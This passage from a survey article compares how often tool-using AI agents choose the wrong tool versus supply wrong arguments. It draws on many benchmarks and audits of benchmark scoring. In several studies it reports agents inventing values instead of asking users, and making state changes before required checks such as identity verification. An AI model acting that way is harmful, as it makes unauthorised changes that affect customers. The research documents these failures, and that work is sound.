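Errors in choosing a tool and errors in using it are also harder to separate than the scores suggest. When a query asked for airports in France, one model chose a tool that returns every airport and accepts no parameters, although another tool could filter by country. *TRAJECT-Bench* counts this as a wrong tool, but the model erred by ignoring the parameters when it chose. The paper calls this "parameter-blind" selection and found it much less often in Kimi K2. Other models confused similar tools, such as two music searches, or called tools that the task didn't need. Models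 were less likely to name the full set of tools as tasks grew longer, and exact match fell most steeply between three and five tools.

### Equal recall, unequal success

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests agents that have to act on pictures. It has 258 scenarios and 511 tools across 16 simulated applications. In one scenario, the agent reads numbers from photographs of products, works out how many of each to buy, and fills a shopping cart, while the user changes the plan halfway through. The agent calls tools by writing Python code, and has to search for each tool before using it.

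Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges each run. A run succeeds only if the agent completes the task, follows every instruction, uses tools validly, causes no unwanted side effects and gets its facts right. The evaluation also measures how many of the tools on a reference path each agent found and how many it called.

| Model | Expected tools found | Expected tools called | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 87.9% | 81.0% | 48.8% |
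| GPT-5.4 | 86.8% | 82.9% | 41.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.0% | 72.9% | 41.5% |
| Qwen 3.5-397B | 77.6% | 71.5% | 35.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 86.9% | 80.6% | 33.7% |
| GLM 4.6V | 70.4% | 66.9% | 19.0% |

The two Claude models had almost the same tool recall (the share of expected tools that a model called), but Opus's task completion rate was 15 percentage points higher. Kimi K2.6 had 10 points lower tool recall than GPT-5.4 but completed just as many tasks. Tool recall therefore does not explain the differences in success among the stronger models, though GLM 4.6V, the weakest of the six, also had the lowest recall.

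Arguments may not explain the difference, because agents with equal recall can also differ in the order of their calls, in the unnecessary calls they make, or in what they tell the user. They can also differ in selection, because recall is an average. An agent that misses one tool in every task can have the same recall as an agent that misses five tools in one task out of five, but the second has a complete set of tools in four fifths of its tasks. Ma and colleagues interpret recall only as agreement with one reference path, because a scenario can have several good solutions.

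The breakdown of failures is better evidence about arguments. Opus failed 132 scenarios, and in 70 of them (53 percent) it carried out the right workflow with wrong information. These 70 cases are 27 percent of all scenarios, a rough estimate of the gap on this benchmark. The estimate is probably high, because some errors may have appeared only in the agent's reply and not in a call.

Most of these mistakes, however, came from misreading images. Opus misidentified an object in 29 of the 70 cases and misread small text in 16. An agent that misreads a price will pass on the wrong price even if it understands the tool, so the figure may not carry over to text-only tasks. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred the role of vision from the judge's verdicts and did not run the same scenarios with and without images. They also give no breakdown for Sonnet, so the 15-point difference between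 the two Claude models remains unexplained.

In the same breakdown, the smallest Qwen 3.5 model, with 4 billion parameters (here meaning internal weights, not tool inputs), did not plan or complete the task at all in 51 percent of its failures. For the 27-billion-parameter model, that share was 30 percent, and wrong information was the most common cause, at 51 percent. Argument errors therefore stand out mainly in models that can already plan the task.

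The judge is somewhat strict. On 100 runs that three experts also marked, it passed 34, while a majority of the experts passed 44, so some of the gap between recall and success comes from scoring. The difference between the Claude models does not come from scoring, since Opus led Sonnet by 16.7 points with Gemini 3.0 Flash as the judge and by 21.7 with a Qwen model.

### Single calls and the Berkeley leaderboard

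Researchers scored tool choice separately from arguments before these benchmarks appeared. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes two examples. RoTBench scores selecting a tool, identifying its parameters and filling in their values as three steps, and adds increasing amounts of noise to see which step fails. MTU-Bench reports selection accuracy and parameter accuracy without using a model as a judge. GTA, from 2024, was among the first benchmarks to give tool-using agents images, but Ma and colleagues point out that it had only 14 tools and no lasting state. One call could not change what a later call would find, so premature calls like the leave agent's would have done no damage.

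The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard gives each request a single mark, which doesn't separate wrong function names from wrong arguments. For single calls, it parses the model's output and compares the function and its arguments with accepted answers. For longer tasks, it also checks the state of a simulated system. Comparing two of its categories gives a rough estimate of how often each error occurs. The model sees only one function in the "simple" category, so it can't pick a wrong one, but has to choose among several in the "multiple" category.

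*Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* gives scores in both categories for four Qwen models on the leaderboard's "live" requests, which come from real users.

| Model | One function offered | Several functions offered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 87.6% | 82.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 83.3% | 76.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.5% | 79.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2% | 72.8% |

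The three larger models fail 12 to 17 percent of the requests that involve no choice of function. Those errors must be mostly in the arguments, apart from cases where the model made no valid call. When these models also have to choose a function, their failure rate rises by only another 5 to 7 points.

This comparison is loose because the two categories contain different requests, and the smallest model does better when it has to choose a function. On the leaderboard's older questions, which its developers wrote, even Qwen3-235B gets only 78.4 percent right when given one function and 95.5 percent when given several. The extra functions can't be the reason for the higher score. The single-function set includes questions in Java and JavaScript, whose rules for writing values probably cause many of the errors.

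Scores fall much further once a task takes several turns. Qwen3-235B gets 90.1 percent on the older single-turn questions overall, but 50.1 percent on multi-turn tasks and 27.1 percent on tasks that require it to store and retrieve memories. Albayaydh and colleagues describe the same pattern across the leaderboard, where models select functions well in a single turn but do much worse when they have to keep track of state or decide whether to call a tool at all. Those lower scores combine every kind of error, so they don't measure the gap itself.

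They also report that using a model's dedicated function-calling mode does not remove errors. In the multiple-function category, models in that mode made the wrong number of calls about 77.5 times on average, compared with 21 for models that wrote their calls as ordinary text.

*Looking Is Not Picking* (2026) scores only whether a model names the right function, using prompts from the live "multiple" category. Three models together did so 78 percent of the time. When a model was unsure, the researchers took its three most likely functions and picked the one whose description received the most attention inside the model. This raised the score to 89.9 percent. When they repeated the test with the leaderboard's check on arguments, they found that the method had improved the choice of function but not the arguments.

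*RecToolBench* (2026) tests agents that recommend products and media in response to vague requests. On easy tasks, which needed only one tool, the proprietary models always chose the right one, and nearly all their calls matched the schema and ran. The best small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, chose correctly only 58 percent of the time.

The benchmark also uses a model to judge whether the arguments suit the request, without comparing them to a reference. Weaker models scored much lower than stronger ones on this measure, even when they had chosen the right tool. The clearest example is Qwen2.5-3B, whose calls ran 95 percent of the time but often had unsuitable arguments. Small models are therefore weak both at choosing tools and at supplying arguments.

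The widest gap is still the 35 points that *Agent Seer* found with a strict count, which requires every detail of the arguments to be right. At the low end, Wang and colleagues found a gap of 9.6 points in a test of spoken requests that each needed one call. Most of the recalculated figures from *TRAJECT-Bench* fall between the two.

### How often benchmarks mark runs wrongly

All of these figures depend on the benchmark identifying good calls correctly. Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* by having three experts review 496 runs from four benchmarks. Two of the benchmarks, MCP-Atlas and LiveMCPBench, give agents large collections of MCP tools and use a language model as the judge. The experts read the full record of each run, including the calls, their results and the final answer, and decided whether the agent had done what the user wanted.

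| Benchmark | Method of scoring | Runs reviewed | Marks the experts rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | final database and message | 112 | 11 (9.8%) |
| MCP-Atlas | model checks claims in the answer | 89 | 12 (13.5%) |
| Berkeley leaderboard | call matching and simulated state | 200 | 40 (20.0%) |
| LiveMCPBench | model judges the run | 95 | 29 (30.5%) |

In total, the experts disagreed with 92 of the 496 marks, or 18.5 percent. Failing a good run and passing a bad one cancel out in a benchmark's average score, so this does not mean that 18.5 percent of the gap is due to scoring error. The audit gives the direction of the errors only for τ²-bench, which failed eight good runs and passed three bad ones. Its success rate was therefore about 4.5 points too low.

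In one of the eight, the user asked an agent to cancel two flight reservations and to give the total cost of any other upcoming flights. The agent made all five expected calls, left the database in the right state and correctly answered $708. The benchmark failed it because the reply did not contain 1628, an incorrect reference total that included the cancelled flights.

The Berkeley leaderboard probably also errs mostly by failing runs that should have passed, judging by the kinds of error the audit describes. In one set of 50 multi-turn tasks, the leaderboard failed 25 runs, 20 of them because the final state did not match the expected one. In some of those 20, the agent had skipped a required action, but in others it had done the job and the mismatch was in punctuation or in a field unrelated to the request.

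The audit also has weaknesses. It tested only one agent on each benchmark and doesn't explain how the researchers chose the runs. One passage describes the experts as reviewing "flagged" runs, and if doubtful cases were more likely to be chosen, the true error rates are lower than the audit's figures. The audit also misclassifies the flight case as one of τ²-bench's retail tasks. Vaghasiya and colleagues use the audit to introduce a rival benchmark, and they report that its scoring agrees with experts 95.5 percent of the time.

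In the earlier example, a benchmark gives an agent 90 percent for selection and 60 percent for adherence, a gap of 30 points. If the benchmark had scoring errors like those in τ²-bench, the true gap would be about 25 points. In an extreme case, where its error rate matched the Berkeley leaderboard's and every error were a good run marked as a failure, the true gap would still be 10 points.

Scoring errors of this kind usually widen the gap, because a tool's name can be checked exactly, but a benchmark's list of acceptable argument values is often partly a guess. One published example in *TRAJECT-Bench* asks for hotel reviews from Priceline, the languages that Booking.com supports and a list of cities. The reference call for the reviews specifies a particular hotel, a limit of 100 and verified guests only. None of these details is in the request, so a model could match them only if the tool's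 schema listed them as defaults. The reference call also returned an error.

The same example also contains a scoring error in the model's favour. Its other two calls take no parameters, so a model that chooses those tools cannot get their arguments wrong.

References can be wrong about selection too, which narrows the measured gap. Another query in the benchmark asks for "a quick read on recent air pollution". The reference uses a tool for historical data, so choosing the tool for current data counts as a mistake, though many users would be happy with either.

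Scores also vary by chance between runs. Vaghasiya and colleagues ran LiveMCPBench 23 times with the same agent and settings, and the scores ranged from 57.9 to 76.8 percent. The agent's behaviour varied, and so did the judging, because the judging model writes new criteria for each task every time. Some benchmarks are more stable. When Ma and colleagues repeated their full test three times for two models, the standard deviation was 1.2 points for one and 0.7 for the other. But a developer who compares a selection score from one LiveMCPBench run with an argument score from another could mistake ordinary variation for a gap of ten points or more.

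Benchmarks also pass runs they should fail, which hides the gap. In one τ²-bench task, a user wanted to return two orders, and the agent transferred the conversation to a human without calling the return tool. The benchmark passed the run because the task's expected result was an unchanged database. Partial credit can have a similar effect. Ma and colleagues also score runs by how closely the final records match the expected ones. The judge failed 48 percent of the Opus runs that scored at least 0.8 on this measure, usually because of a missed instruction, a wrong fact or an unwanted change.

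The baseline model in *Exploring Agentic Tool-Calling Decisions via Uncertainty-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* shows the same problem in a single call. It ran its count on a folder's name, then set a support ticket's priority correctly by luck. A model trained with the paper's method ran the count on both files and set the same priority. A check of the ticket would have given both models the same mark, although only the trained model passed the correct argument.

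## How arguments go wrong

The mistakes an agent makes with an argument depend partly on where the value comes from. The values in the leave request come from four kinds of source.

| Source | Value in the leave request | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request | 3 August as the start date | The user leaves the value out or words it ambiguously |
| The tool's documentation | "annual" as the spelling of the leave type | The description is missing or wrong, or the agent ignores it |
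| An earlier result | the employee's ID | The agent copies the wrong item or makes one up |
| Inference | 7 August as the last day of leave | The agent reasons badly or copies a nearby value instead |

A tool's documentation supplies default values, accepted spellings and formats. In *More Vulnerable than You Think*, Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025) removed parts of this documentation and tested nine models on tasks from ToolBench, a large set of requests that require real web APIs. Deleting parameter descriptions lowered task completion by 3.9 points on average, while deleting descriptions of what each tool does lowered it by 1.9. They suggest that a model can often guess a tool's purpose from its parameters, but can't infer from that purpose which values the parameters accept. GPT-4o was the only model that lost slightly more when tool descriptions were missing.

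The value an agent needs may be deep inside a long earlier result. In an example from *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an agent renting a car needs a vehicle ID that appears almost 3,000 characters into an 8,560-character search result. According to *ToolLIFT*, a model may confuse the sources of its arguments or invent values as the context grows. In a long chain of calls, a value can also be out of date by the time the agent uses it.

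An agent has to infer some values, such as the last day of leave, because it has nothing to copy. Other values, such as the text of an email, have no single source. *SAP* (2026), a method for generating training conversations, labels the source of every argument and has a separate label for values that the agent creates. Another label marks fallback values, which the agent uses when the intended source is unavailable. *SAP* requires a test run of any call that contains a fallback value.

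The source of an argument's value doesn't by itself determine how likely the value is to be wrong. One dataset that Ma, Wang and colleagues used pairs 630 correct calls with wrong calls that real models had made. Values that matched a default in the schema were right 77 percent of the time, and values visible in the conversation were right 75 percent of the time. Half of the calls are wrong by design, so the percentages themselves mean little, but the comparison suggests that defaults are no more error-prone than values the user stated.

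Developers also write prompt rules to prevent wrong arguments. The prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* (2026), a benchmark of agents with unreliable tools, fixes the choice of tool in advance, so the model only has to fill in the arguments. The model may use only evidence from the request or earlier results, and must not copy incomplete fields from failed calls or invent IDs, amounts or dates.

### What a schema check catches

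*SpatialCraft* (2026), which describes agents for spatial reasoning, sorts failed calls by the first check they fail: parsing, tool name, argument validation, or execution. None of these checks would catch the wrong end date in the leave request.

*ToolMATH* (2026), a benchmark of mathematical problems, counts an error as a "wrong parameter value" only if the argument has the right type. It classes missing fields, wrong types and broken JSON as formatting errors. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), which tests whether models can criticise faulty calls, instead separates errors in a parameter's name from errors in its value, and counts wrongly formatted values among the latter. It traces wrong names mostly to models misunderstanding the task or forgetting what the tool requires, and wrong values to models ignoring the expected format or overlooking a detail of the task.

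Whether a mistake breaks the schema depends partly on how strict the schema is. Suppose a tool takes a two-letter country code and the agent writes "Australia". If the schema lists the permitted codes, the validator rejects the call. If the schema requires only text, the call goes through, and the tool may then reject the value or misread it.

Wrong values were the most common argument error in *Agent Seer*, which classified each faulty record by its lowest-scoring aspect. They accounted for 223 of 360 records, or 62 percent. Wrong formats, types and names and missing parameters together accounted for 93, and irrelevant arguments for the other 44. Errors were most common in optional parameters with unclear meanings and were concentrated in a few tools, especially the one for Git, a version-control system. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which studied how to detect bad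 calls from a model's internal activity, found a more even mix, with most models regularly making both value and type errors.

A second model can review the values that a schema check can't judge, but it also makes mistakes. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested seven such judges and found that they accepted correct defaults 14 to 51 points less often than correct values from the conversation, even though they could see the defaults in the schema. In another test, when the researchers hid the source of the correct value and left a wrong value in view, the four judges they tested tended to prefer the wrong one.

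### Five kinds of argument failure

Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Butterfly Effects in Toolchains*, classified only argument errors, which they sorted into five categories. Three annotators read runs by ToolLLaMA, an open model trained to use tools, and revised their categories until they agreed almost perfectly.

| Failure | What the user wanted | What the agent did | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
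| Missing information | the likely gender of someone called Alex from the United States | gave the name but not the country | The tool answered "male" |
| Redundant information | tech jobs for a project manager | limited the search to the US, which the user had not mentioned | The tool returned a narrower list |
| Hallucinated name | page 5 of the threads on a message board | wrote 5 under page_size, which the tool doesn't have | The tool rejected the call |
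| Task deviation | search suggestions for "Bonds" in Australia | set the region to "US" | The tool returned results for the wrong country |
| Specification mismatch | the same suggestions | set the region to "Australia" instead of "AU" | The call failed |

The leave agent's wrong end date is a task deviation. Calls with this kind of error usually run, but some fail. In another of the paper's examples, a user wanted the first three articles on dark matter, and the agent filled a field for article IDs with 0, 1, 2 and 3. The tool rejected the IDs, and the agent sent the same call again before giving up.

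Missing information makes the call fail if the parameter is required. If the parameter is optional, as in the case of Alex, the tool returns a less precise answer and no error. Redundant information almost never triggers an error, and it can be hard to tell from a sensible assumption. For example, an agent that knew the project manager lived in the US would have been right to limit the search.

*ToolScan* (Kokane, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) had earlier defined seven types of error across all of tool use, only three of which concern arguments. The table gives error rates for the most successful of the 13 models tested and for a much weaker one.

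| Type of error | Closest category in *Butterfly Effects* | GPT-4 | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too few calls | none | 16% | 51% |
| Wrong argument value | task deviation, missing information | 6% | 79% |
| Wrong argument name | hallucinated name | 6% | 53% |
| Wrong argument type | specification mismatch | 7% | 48% |
| Repeated call | none | 0% | 46% |
| Nonexistent function | none | 6% | 40% |
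| Invalid format | none | 0% | 77% |

Making too few calls was the most frequent error in each of the six most successful models but in none of the other seven. Kokane and colleagues attribute this to GPT models often stopping after they answered the first part of a request, and to models confusing similar tools, such as one that searches patents by title and another that searches by title and date. Both problems are closer to selection errors than to argument errors. These results therefore go against the usual pattern of choosing the right tools and using them wrongly, at least for 2024 models on requests that needed about six calls each.

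The category for wrong values includes both silent mistakes and visible ones, such as missing required arguments. In one silent case, a user asked for jokes about food and GPT-3.5 requested the category "workplace". Several models also omitted optional parameters for sorting or limiting results, and *Agent Seer* found the same problem two years later. A validator can't help much with these omissions, because a call without its optional parameters is still valid.

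### Which source produces which failure

Xiong, Huang and colleagues then tested where the failures come from. For each of four models they took 600 runs in which the agent had filled in the arguments correctly. They made 15 kinds of change to the request, the tool's documentation or the results of earlier calls, and compared the agent's new arguments with the original ones. The table shows how often the arguments deviated from the task after four of these changes.

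| Model | Value removed from the request | Value described indirectly | Wrong type in the documentation | Field names restyled in results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 58.5% | 27.3% | 46.0% | 18.9% |
| ToolLLaMA-v2 | 55.2% | 17.0% | 37.8% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.9% | 28.2% | 49.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Plus | 43.0% | 17.0% | 14.2% | 7.9% |

The researchers didn't publish failure rates for unchanged inputs, but the last column is a rough substitute. It covers runs in which they changed only the style of field names, for instance by adding underscores, which shouldn't affect the task. The two GPT models still deviated in about a fifth of those runs, probably because their answers vary between runs. Compared with that column, removing a value from the request added 31 to 54 points, and describing the value indirectly, so that the agent had to infer it, added 8 to 16.

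A wrong data type in the documentation was the main cause of specification mismatches, which occurred in 20.5 to 24 percent of runs after that change and in no more than 7.3 percent after any other change to it. Deleting the descriptions of required parameters mostly led to missing information, most often in ToolLLaMA, where it occurred in 22 percent of runs.

Hallucinated parameter names were rare, at 3.7 percent or less, and their rate hardly varied with the input. Xiong, Huang and colleagues conclude that these errors come from the model itself and need further training to fix. This may be right, but none of the 15 changes altered a parameter's name, so the experiment could not show whether confusing names cause these errors.

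Changes to earlier results had little effect on arguments, even when the researchers replaced informative field names with labels such as "Object_1". This evidence is limited because most of the values in these tasks came from the user's request. Broken JSON in the results harmed the final answer more than the arguments. GPT-4o-mini's task accuracy was 56 percent with broken JSON, compared with about 85 percent with restyled names, but its arguments did not deviate more often.

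The runs with a removed value are the clearest case of calls that succeed but do the wrong thing. For three of the four models, 96 to 98 percent of API calls still succeeded, although roughly half or more of the runs had deviated from the task. The wrong data type lowered the API success rate by 9 to 15 percentage points in all four models, so an application could have detected some of those errors.

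A high rate of deviation is unsurprising, since no agent could reliably recover a value that the request no longer contained. The rate also overstates the harm, as task accuracy was only 4 to 17 points lower than with the restyled names, perhaps because an answer about the wrong country still fits a request that names no country. Agents sometimes recovered the value, either from the rest of the request, as when "Japanese language (ja)" lost its code, or by calling another tool to look it up. Often, though, they made up a value and called the tool with it.

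### Guessing instead of asking

An agent that lacks a value can ask the user for it. In *Learning to Ask*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024) examined how often models do so. They first had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 APIs. Of the requests they judged problematic, 56 percent lacked key information (for example, the time for an alarm), 17.3 percent contained wrong information, 15.3 percent asked for something the tools couldn't do, and 11.3 percent were ambiguous. Albayaydh and colleagues treat this classification of input faults as a complement to *ToolScan*, which covers output faults.

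The researchers then altered 200 clear requests to create a benchmark, NoisyToolBench, and gave each model a simulated user who could answer questions. They ran the benchmark once with an ordinary prompt that asks the model to reason step by step, and once with added instructions to check for missing or wrong details and ask about them before calling a tool. These are the results for requests that lacked key information.

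| Model | Asked the right question: ordinary prompt | With instructions to ask | Made the right calls: ordinary prompt | With instructions to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 94% | 48% | 62% |
| GPT-4o | 52% | 90% | 48% | 58% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 44% | 70% | 40% | 52% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24% | 54% | 26% | 50% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10% | 80% | 22% | 52% |
| o3-mini | 0% | 78% | 16% | 54% |

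The two models trained for long reasoning, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, asked about missing values least often under the ordinary prompt. Wang, Shi and colleagues say models guess because they learn by predicting the next piece of text, and a plausible value is always a likely continuation, but they didn't test this explanation. With the instructions, o3-mini went from never asking to asking the right question in 78 percent of cases, so it could recognise a missing value but didn't ask about it by default.

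Asking questions did not eliminate argument errors. With the added instructions, GPT-4o asked the right question 90 percent of the time but made all the right calls only 58 percent of the time. Some of those failures may have been wrong tools rather than wrong arguments, because the score doesn't separate the two. The user was simulated and the scoring was automated. In a check of 50 cases, the scorer agreed with human annotators 90 percent of the time.

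All of these models are now old, and newer ones may ask more readily. But benchmark designers evidently still expect models to guess, since the 2026 prompt in *Beyond Function Calling* forbids it.

### Planting errors in a run

Wrong arguments would do little damage if agents noticed and corrected them. Xiong, Wang and colleagues tested whether agents do so by cutting off runs partway and adding a faulty call that the agent appeared to have made. The call used the wrong tool, left its parameters empty, misnamed a parameter or contained a wrong value. The researchers then let the agent continue and compared its completion rate with the rate on the same tasks without the planted error.

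One paper reports that most parameter errors lowered task success by more than 12 percent, compared with less than 8 percent for a wrong tool. Its detailed results don't fully support this. Its table gives the drops in percentage points, and only 8 of the 27 combinations of model and parameter error show a drop of more than 12 points. As relative changes, 13 of the 27 drops exceed 12 percent, still less than half. A wrong tool lowered task success by more than 8 points for both Llama models.

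Averages of the same results give a more accurate picture.

| Planted error | Average drop, three proprietary models | Average drop, six open models |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong tool | 2.3 points | 6.7 points |
| Empty parameters | 3.0 points | 8.4 points |
| Wrong parameter name | 5.0 points | 10.3 points |
| Wrong parameter value | 3.7 points | 15.6 points |

The claim is right about the direction of the effect, since a wrong value did more damage than a wrong tool in every one of the nine models except the smaller Llama. In the open models, it did more than twice as much damage on average. The proprietary models recovered fairly well from every kind of error, and none lost as many as 7 points.

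Xiong, Wang and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that an agent often notices when it has picked the wrong tool and tries another, but after entering a wrong value it tends to trust the result and continue. This is plausible, since an unsuitable tool often returns results that look out of place, while a search for the wrong country returns a normal list. However, they don't report how often agents noticed each kind of error. The tasks probably also differed between the two kinds. With no error planted, GPT-4o completed 84.2 percent of the tasks used for wrong tools but only 74.2 percent of those used for wrong values.

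Larger models recovered better from misnamed parameters than from wrong values. The drop from a misnamed parameter shrank from 8.4 to 2.2 points between the 7B and 72B versions of Qwen2.5, and from 15.4 to 6.5 points between the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. The larger Qwen also lost almost nothing from empty parameters. But the drop from a wrong value barely changed in Qwen, from 13.6 to 13 points, and shrank only from 13 to 10.6 points in Llama.

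The researchers suggest that size helps a model follow instructions, which is enough to fix a parameter's name or fill an empty field, but does less for the reasoning needed to notice a wrong value. Part of the explanation may be simpler. A misnamed parameter usually triggers an error message, while a wrong value often doesn't. Neither explanation implies a permanent limit, because GPT-4o lost only 2.4 points after a wrong value.

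### What remains as models improve

*When Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Help?* (Zhao, Chen and Su, 2026) records how tool calls fail in weaker and stronger models. Six small open models, working alone or in teams, answered 165 questions from GAIA, a test that requires web searches, file reading and calculation. Of their 78,295 tool calls, 70.8 percent failed.

| Model | Calls that failed | Most common kinds of failure |
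|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 81.6% | malformed calls that the software rejected (41.9% of failures) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.6% | output that the software could not parse (45.1%) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 52.0% | malformed calls that the software rejected (54.0%) |
| Qwen3-4B | 15.7% | calls that ran with an error or returned nothing |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.0% | calls that ran with an error or returned nothing |
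| Qwen3-14B | 18.6% | calls that ran with an error or returned nothing |

The overall failure rate mostly reflects the weaker models, which made far more calls. The tool usually did not run when these models called it, whereas the three stronger models got it to run but often gave it a poor search query or faulty code. Even the stronger models are weak by current standards, since the best answered about 24 percent of the questions correctly. Among the three, the largest had the highest failure rate, so failure rates did not fall steadily with model size.

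When a call fails with an error, the agent gets a message, and an empty result at least hints at a problem. Calls that returned a plausible but wrong result counted as successes. In another study, some find-and-replace calls reported success but changed nothing, and these would also have counted as successes. The figures therefore understate the share of semantic errors, probably most of all in the stronger models.

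The selection-adherence gap can shrink while the remaining errors become harder to find. Suppose an agent chooses the right tools in 90 of 100 tasks but gets the arguments wrong in 30 of those, 20 times by breaking the schema and 10 times by supplying a plausible wrong value. A schema validator catches the first 20. If a better model makes no schema errors but supplies just as many plausible wrong values, the gap falls from 30 points to 10, and the validator catches none of the remaining errors. Better models will probably supply fewer plausible wrong values too, which would narrow the gap further. The proprietary models' quick recovery from planted values suggests this.

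Some strong models still make format errors. In *AgentEscapeBench*, which gives agents unfamiliar tools in puzzles of increasing difficulty, GPT-5 omitted required parameters an average of 8.7 times per puzzle at one of the middle levels. It was also the only model that regularly got the format of its calls wrong. MiniMax-M2 omitted them 13.4 times per puzzle at the hardest level. The invented fields that Ronacher found in calls by newer Claude models are similar. A model's training may suit some tools' conventions better than others, and an otherwise capable model can then fail on a simple format.

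In the strongest models, more of the failures now come after the tool calls. *MCP-Atlas* (2026) classifies about 6,900 failures by 20 models and attributes 36.7 percent to tool use and the rest to reasoning. For o3 Pro, the share due to tool use was 57.6 percent, largely because it often called no tool at all, which is not an argument error. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 rarely stopped early, but in 19.8 and 25 percent of their failures, respectively, they drew faulty conclusions from the evidence they had collected. Neither a selection score nor an argument score would measure those mistakes.

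## How order and earlier mistakes affect later calls

The leave agent has to call get_employee first because every other tool needs the ID it returns. It should also call check_conflicts before submit_leave, but only because the company wants to avoid conflicts. Skipping get_employee will probably produce an error message, while submitting before the check gives the agent no sign that anything is wrong. Either mistake can also cause errors in later calls.

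### Why one call must come before another

Many tools depend on an earlier result. In *Tool Recommendation for Multi-Step Agents*, Partee, Stevens and colleagues (2026) found that 504 of the 1,181 tools (43 percent) in the toolkits their company, Arcade, builds for business agents need an identifier that only a prior call produces. For example, an agent can't edit an issue in Linear, a project-tracking application, until it has found the issue. If a search for suitable tools returns the editing tool but not the finding tool, its recall is 50 percent, but the agent can't complete the task.

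Calls may need a fixed order for reasons other than a missing value. *AgentSkiller* (2026), which describes a method for generating training tasks, also lists required states, such as being logged in, and orders that are typical but not required, such as viewing an item before adding it to a cart. The leave request illustrates another reason, a rule that people must follow but the software doesn't enforce.

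| Reason for the order | Example | If the agent ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| A later call needs a value | get_employee before get_balance | It has to invent an ID, which usually causes an error |
| The software requires a state | logging in before submitting | The tool refuses the call |
| A policy requires a check | check_conflicts before submit_leave | The call runs normally |
| The order is merely typical | get_balance before check_conflicts | Nothing goes wrong |

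Maps of tool dependencies can easily miss policy checks. *ParaAgent* (2026) used language models to judge more than three million pairs of tools from a library of 50,011. It found 43,087 relations in which one tool needs a value or state from another, and 104,416 in which the order is optional and varies with the task. The conflict check would probably count as optional, because submit_leave uses nothing that check_conflicts returns. An agent that learned the order of calls from such a map would learn to look up the ID first, but not necessarily to check for conflicts.

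### Skipped checks and premature actions

*MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents follow an order that exists only in a written manual. The researchers had a language model turn manuals for airlines, shops, hardware purchasing and other settings into 285 tasks with automatic checks. A check can require a call, forbid one, or require one call to come before another, such as checking the inventory before sending someone to fetch an item from the warehouse. Because the model could misread a manual, it also wrote a separate description of the rules, and a logic solver looked for conflicts between that description and the checks. The researchers then inspected the remaining tasks by hand.

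Six models attempted every task five times and failed 10,895 checks. In 76 percent of these failures, the agent never made a call that the check required. The missing calls were mostly lookups, such as fetching an item's details (615 failures) or checking the inventory (449). Agents skipped a required call much more often than they made the right calls in the wrong order.

The 76 percent includes some argument errors, because a call with the wrong arguments counts as missing. When an agent actually skips a lookup, its tool recall falls, which did not happen when the leave agent submitted early. If the pattern in these tasks is typical, pure order errors make up a small part of the selection-adherence gap.

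Skipping a lookup can lead a model to make a change it shouldn't. In one retail task, a customer wanted to swap an item in an order and charge the difference to a card. Qwen3.6 36B looked up the customer, the order, both items and the product, found that the order could no longer be changed, and correctly changed nothing. Two smaller models looked up only the order and changed it immediately. Each model behaved the same way in all five of its attempts.

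Anand and colleagues also measured how often an agent called a tool that changes something before any tool that only reads.

| Setting | Qwen3.6 36B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-OSS 20B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 4 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 0% | 4.5% | 31.4% | 30.0% | 15.5% |
| Retail | 0% | 0% | 8.4% | 1.4% | 0% |
| Telecom | 20.0% | 38.1% | 20.0% | 34.2% | 40.6% |
| Cabin safety | 38.1% | 35.2% | 56.5% | 65.1% | 66.3% |

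These rates are a rough measure of premature action. They exclude the retail failure above, because both smaller models read the order before they changed it. They may also include harmless runs, since a manual sometimes allows an agent to act at once. The rates differ as much between settings as between models, so a single rate for a model would mean little.

*Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Bin Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) applies a stricter test by looking for one specific check. In its 97 banking tasks, the agent must verify a customer's identity before changing anything. Claude Haiku 4.5 made at least one change before verifying identity in 41.7 percent of tasks when its instructions contained all the documents it needed, and in 12.5 percent when it had to search for them. Qwen3.5-Flash did so in 14.6 percent of tasks when it had to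 search. In the other seven combinations of model and document access, the rate was between 1 and 10 percent.

The rate also depends on which language model plays the customer. Qwen3.5-Flash acted too early in 32 percent of the tasks for which it had all the documents when GPT-4o-mini played the customer, and in 10.4 percent when DeepSeek-V4-Pro did. Lim and colleagues explain that a weaker model is worse at playing the customer's part in the identity check, so more conversations reach a change before the agent has verified the customer.

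A low rate doesn't always mean an agent is careful. Three small open models made only 0.33 to 0.54 changes per task, compared with 3.5 to 5.3 for the larger models, because they rarely reached the point of making one. In one task, Gemma 4 looked up the same customer's name 27 times and made no other calls.

Software can enforce a policy the way a missing value does, by blocking a call until an earlier step is done. Lim and colleagues added a rule that blocked every change until the agent had verified the customer. With the rule in place, DeepSeek-V4-Pro made none of its 467 changes before verification, and its success rate stayed about the same.

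The banking benchmark's developers, whom Lim and colleagues cite, attributed only about 5 percent of failures to agents that ignored an unstated rule about the order of steps, such as the need to settle a dispute before raising a credit limit. This is further evidence that order errors are a small share of failures, though a single one can matter a great deal in a bank.

### Showing the agent only the next tool

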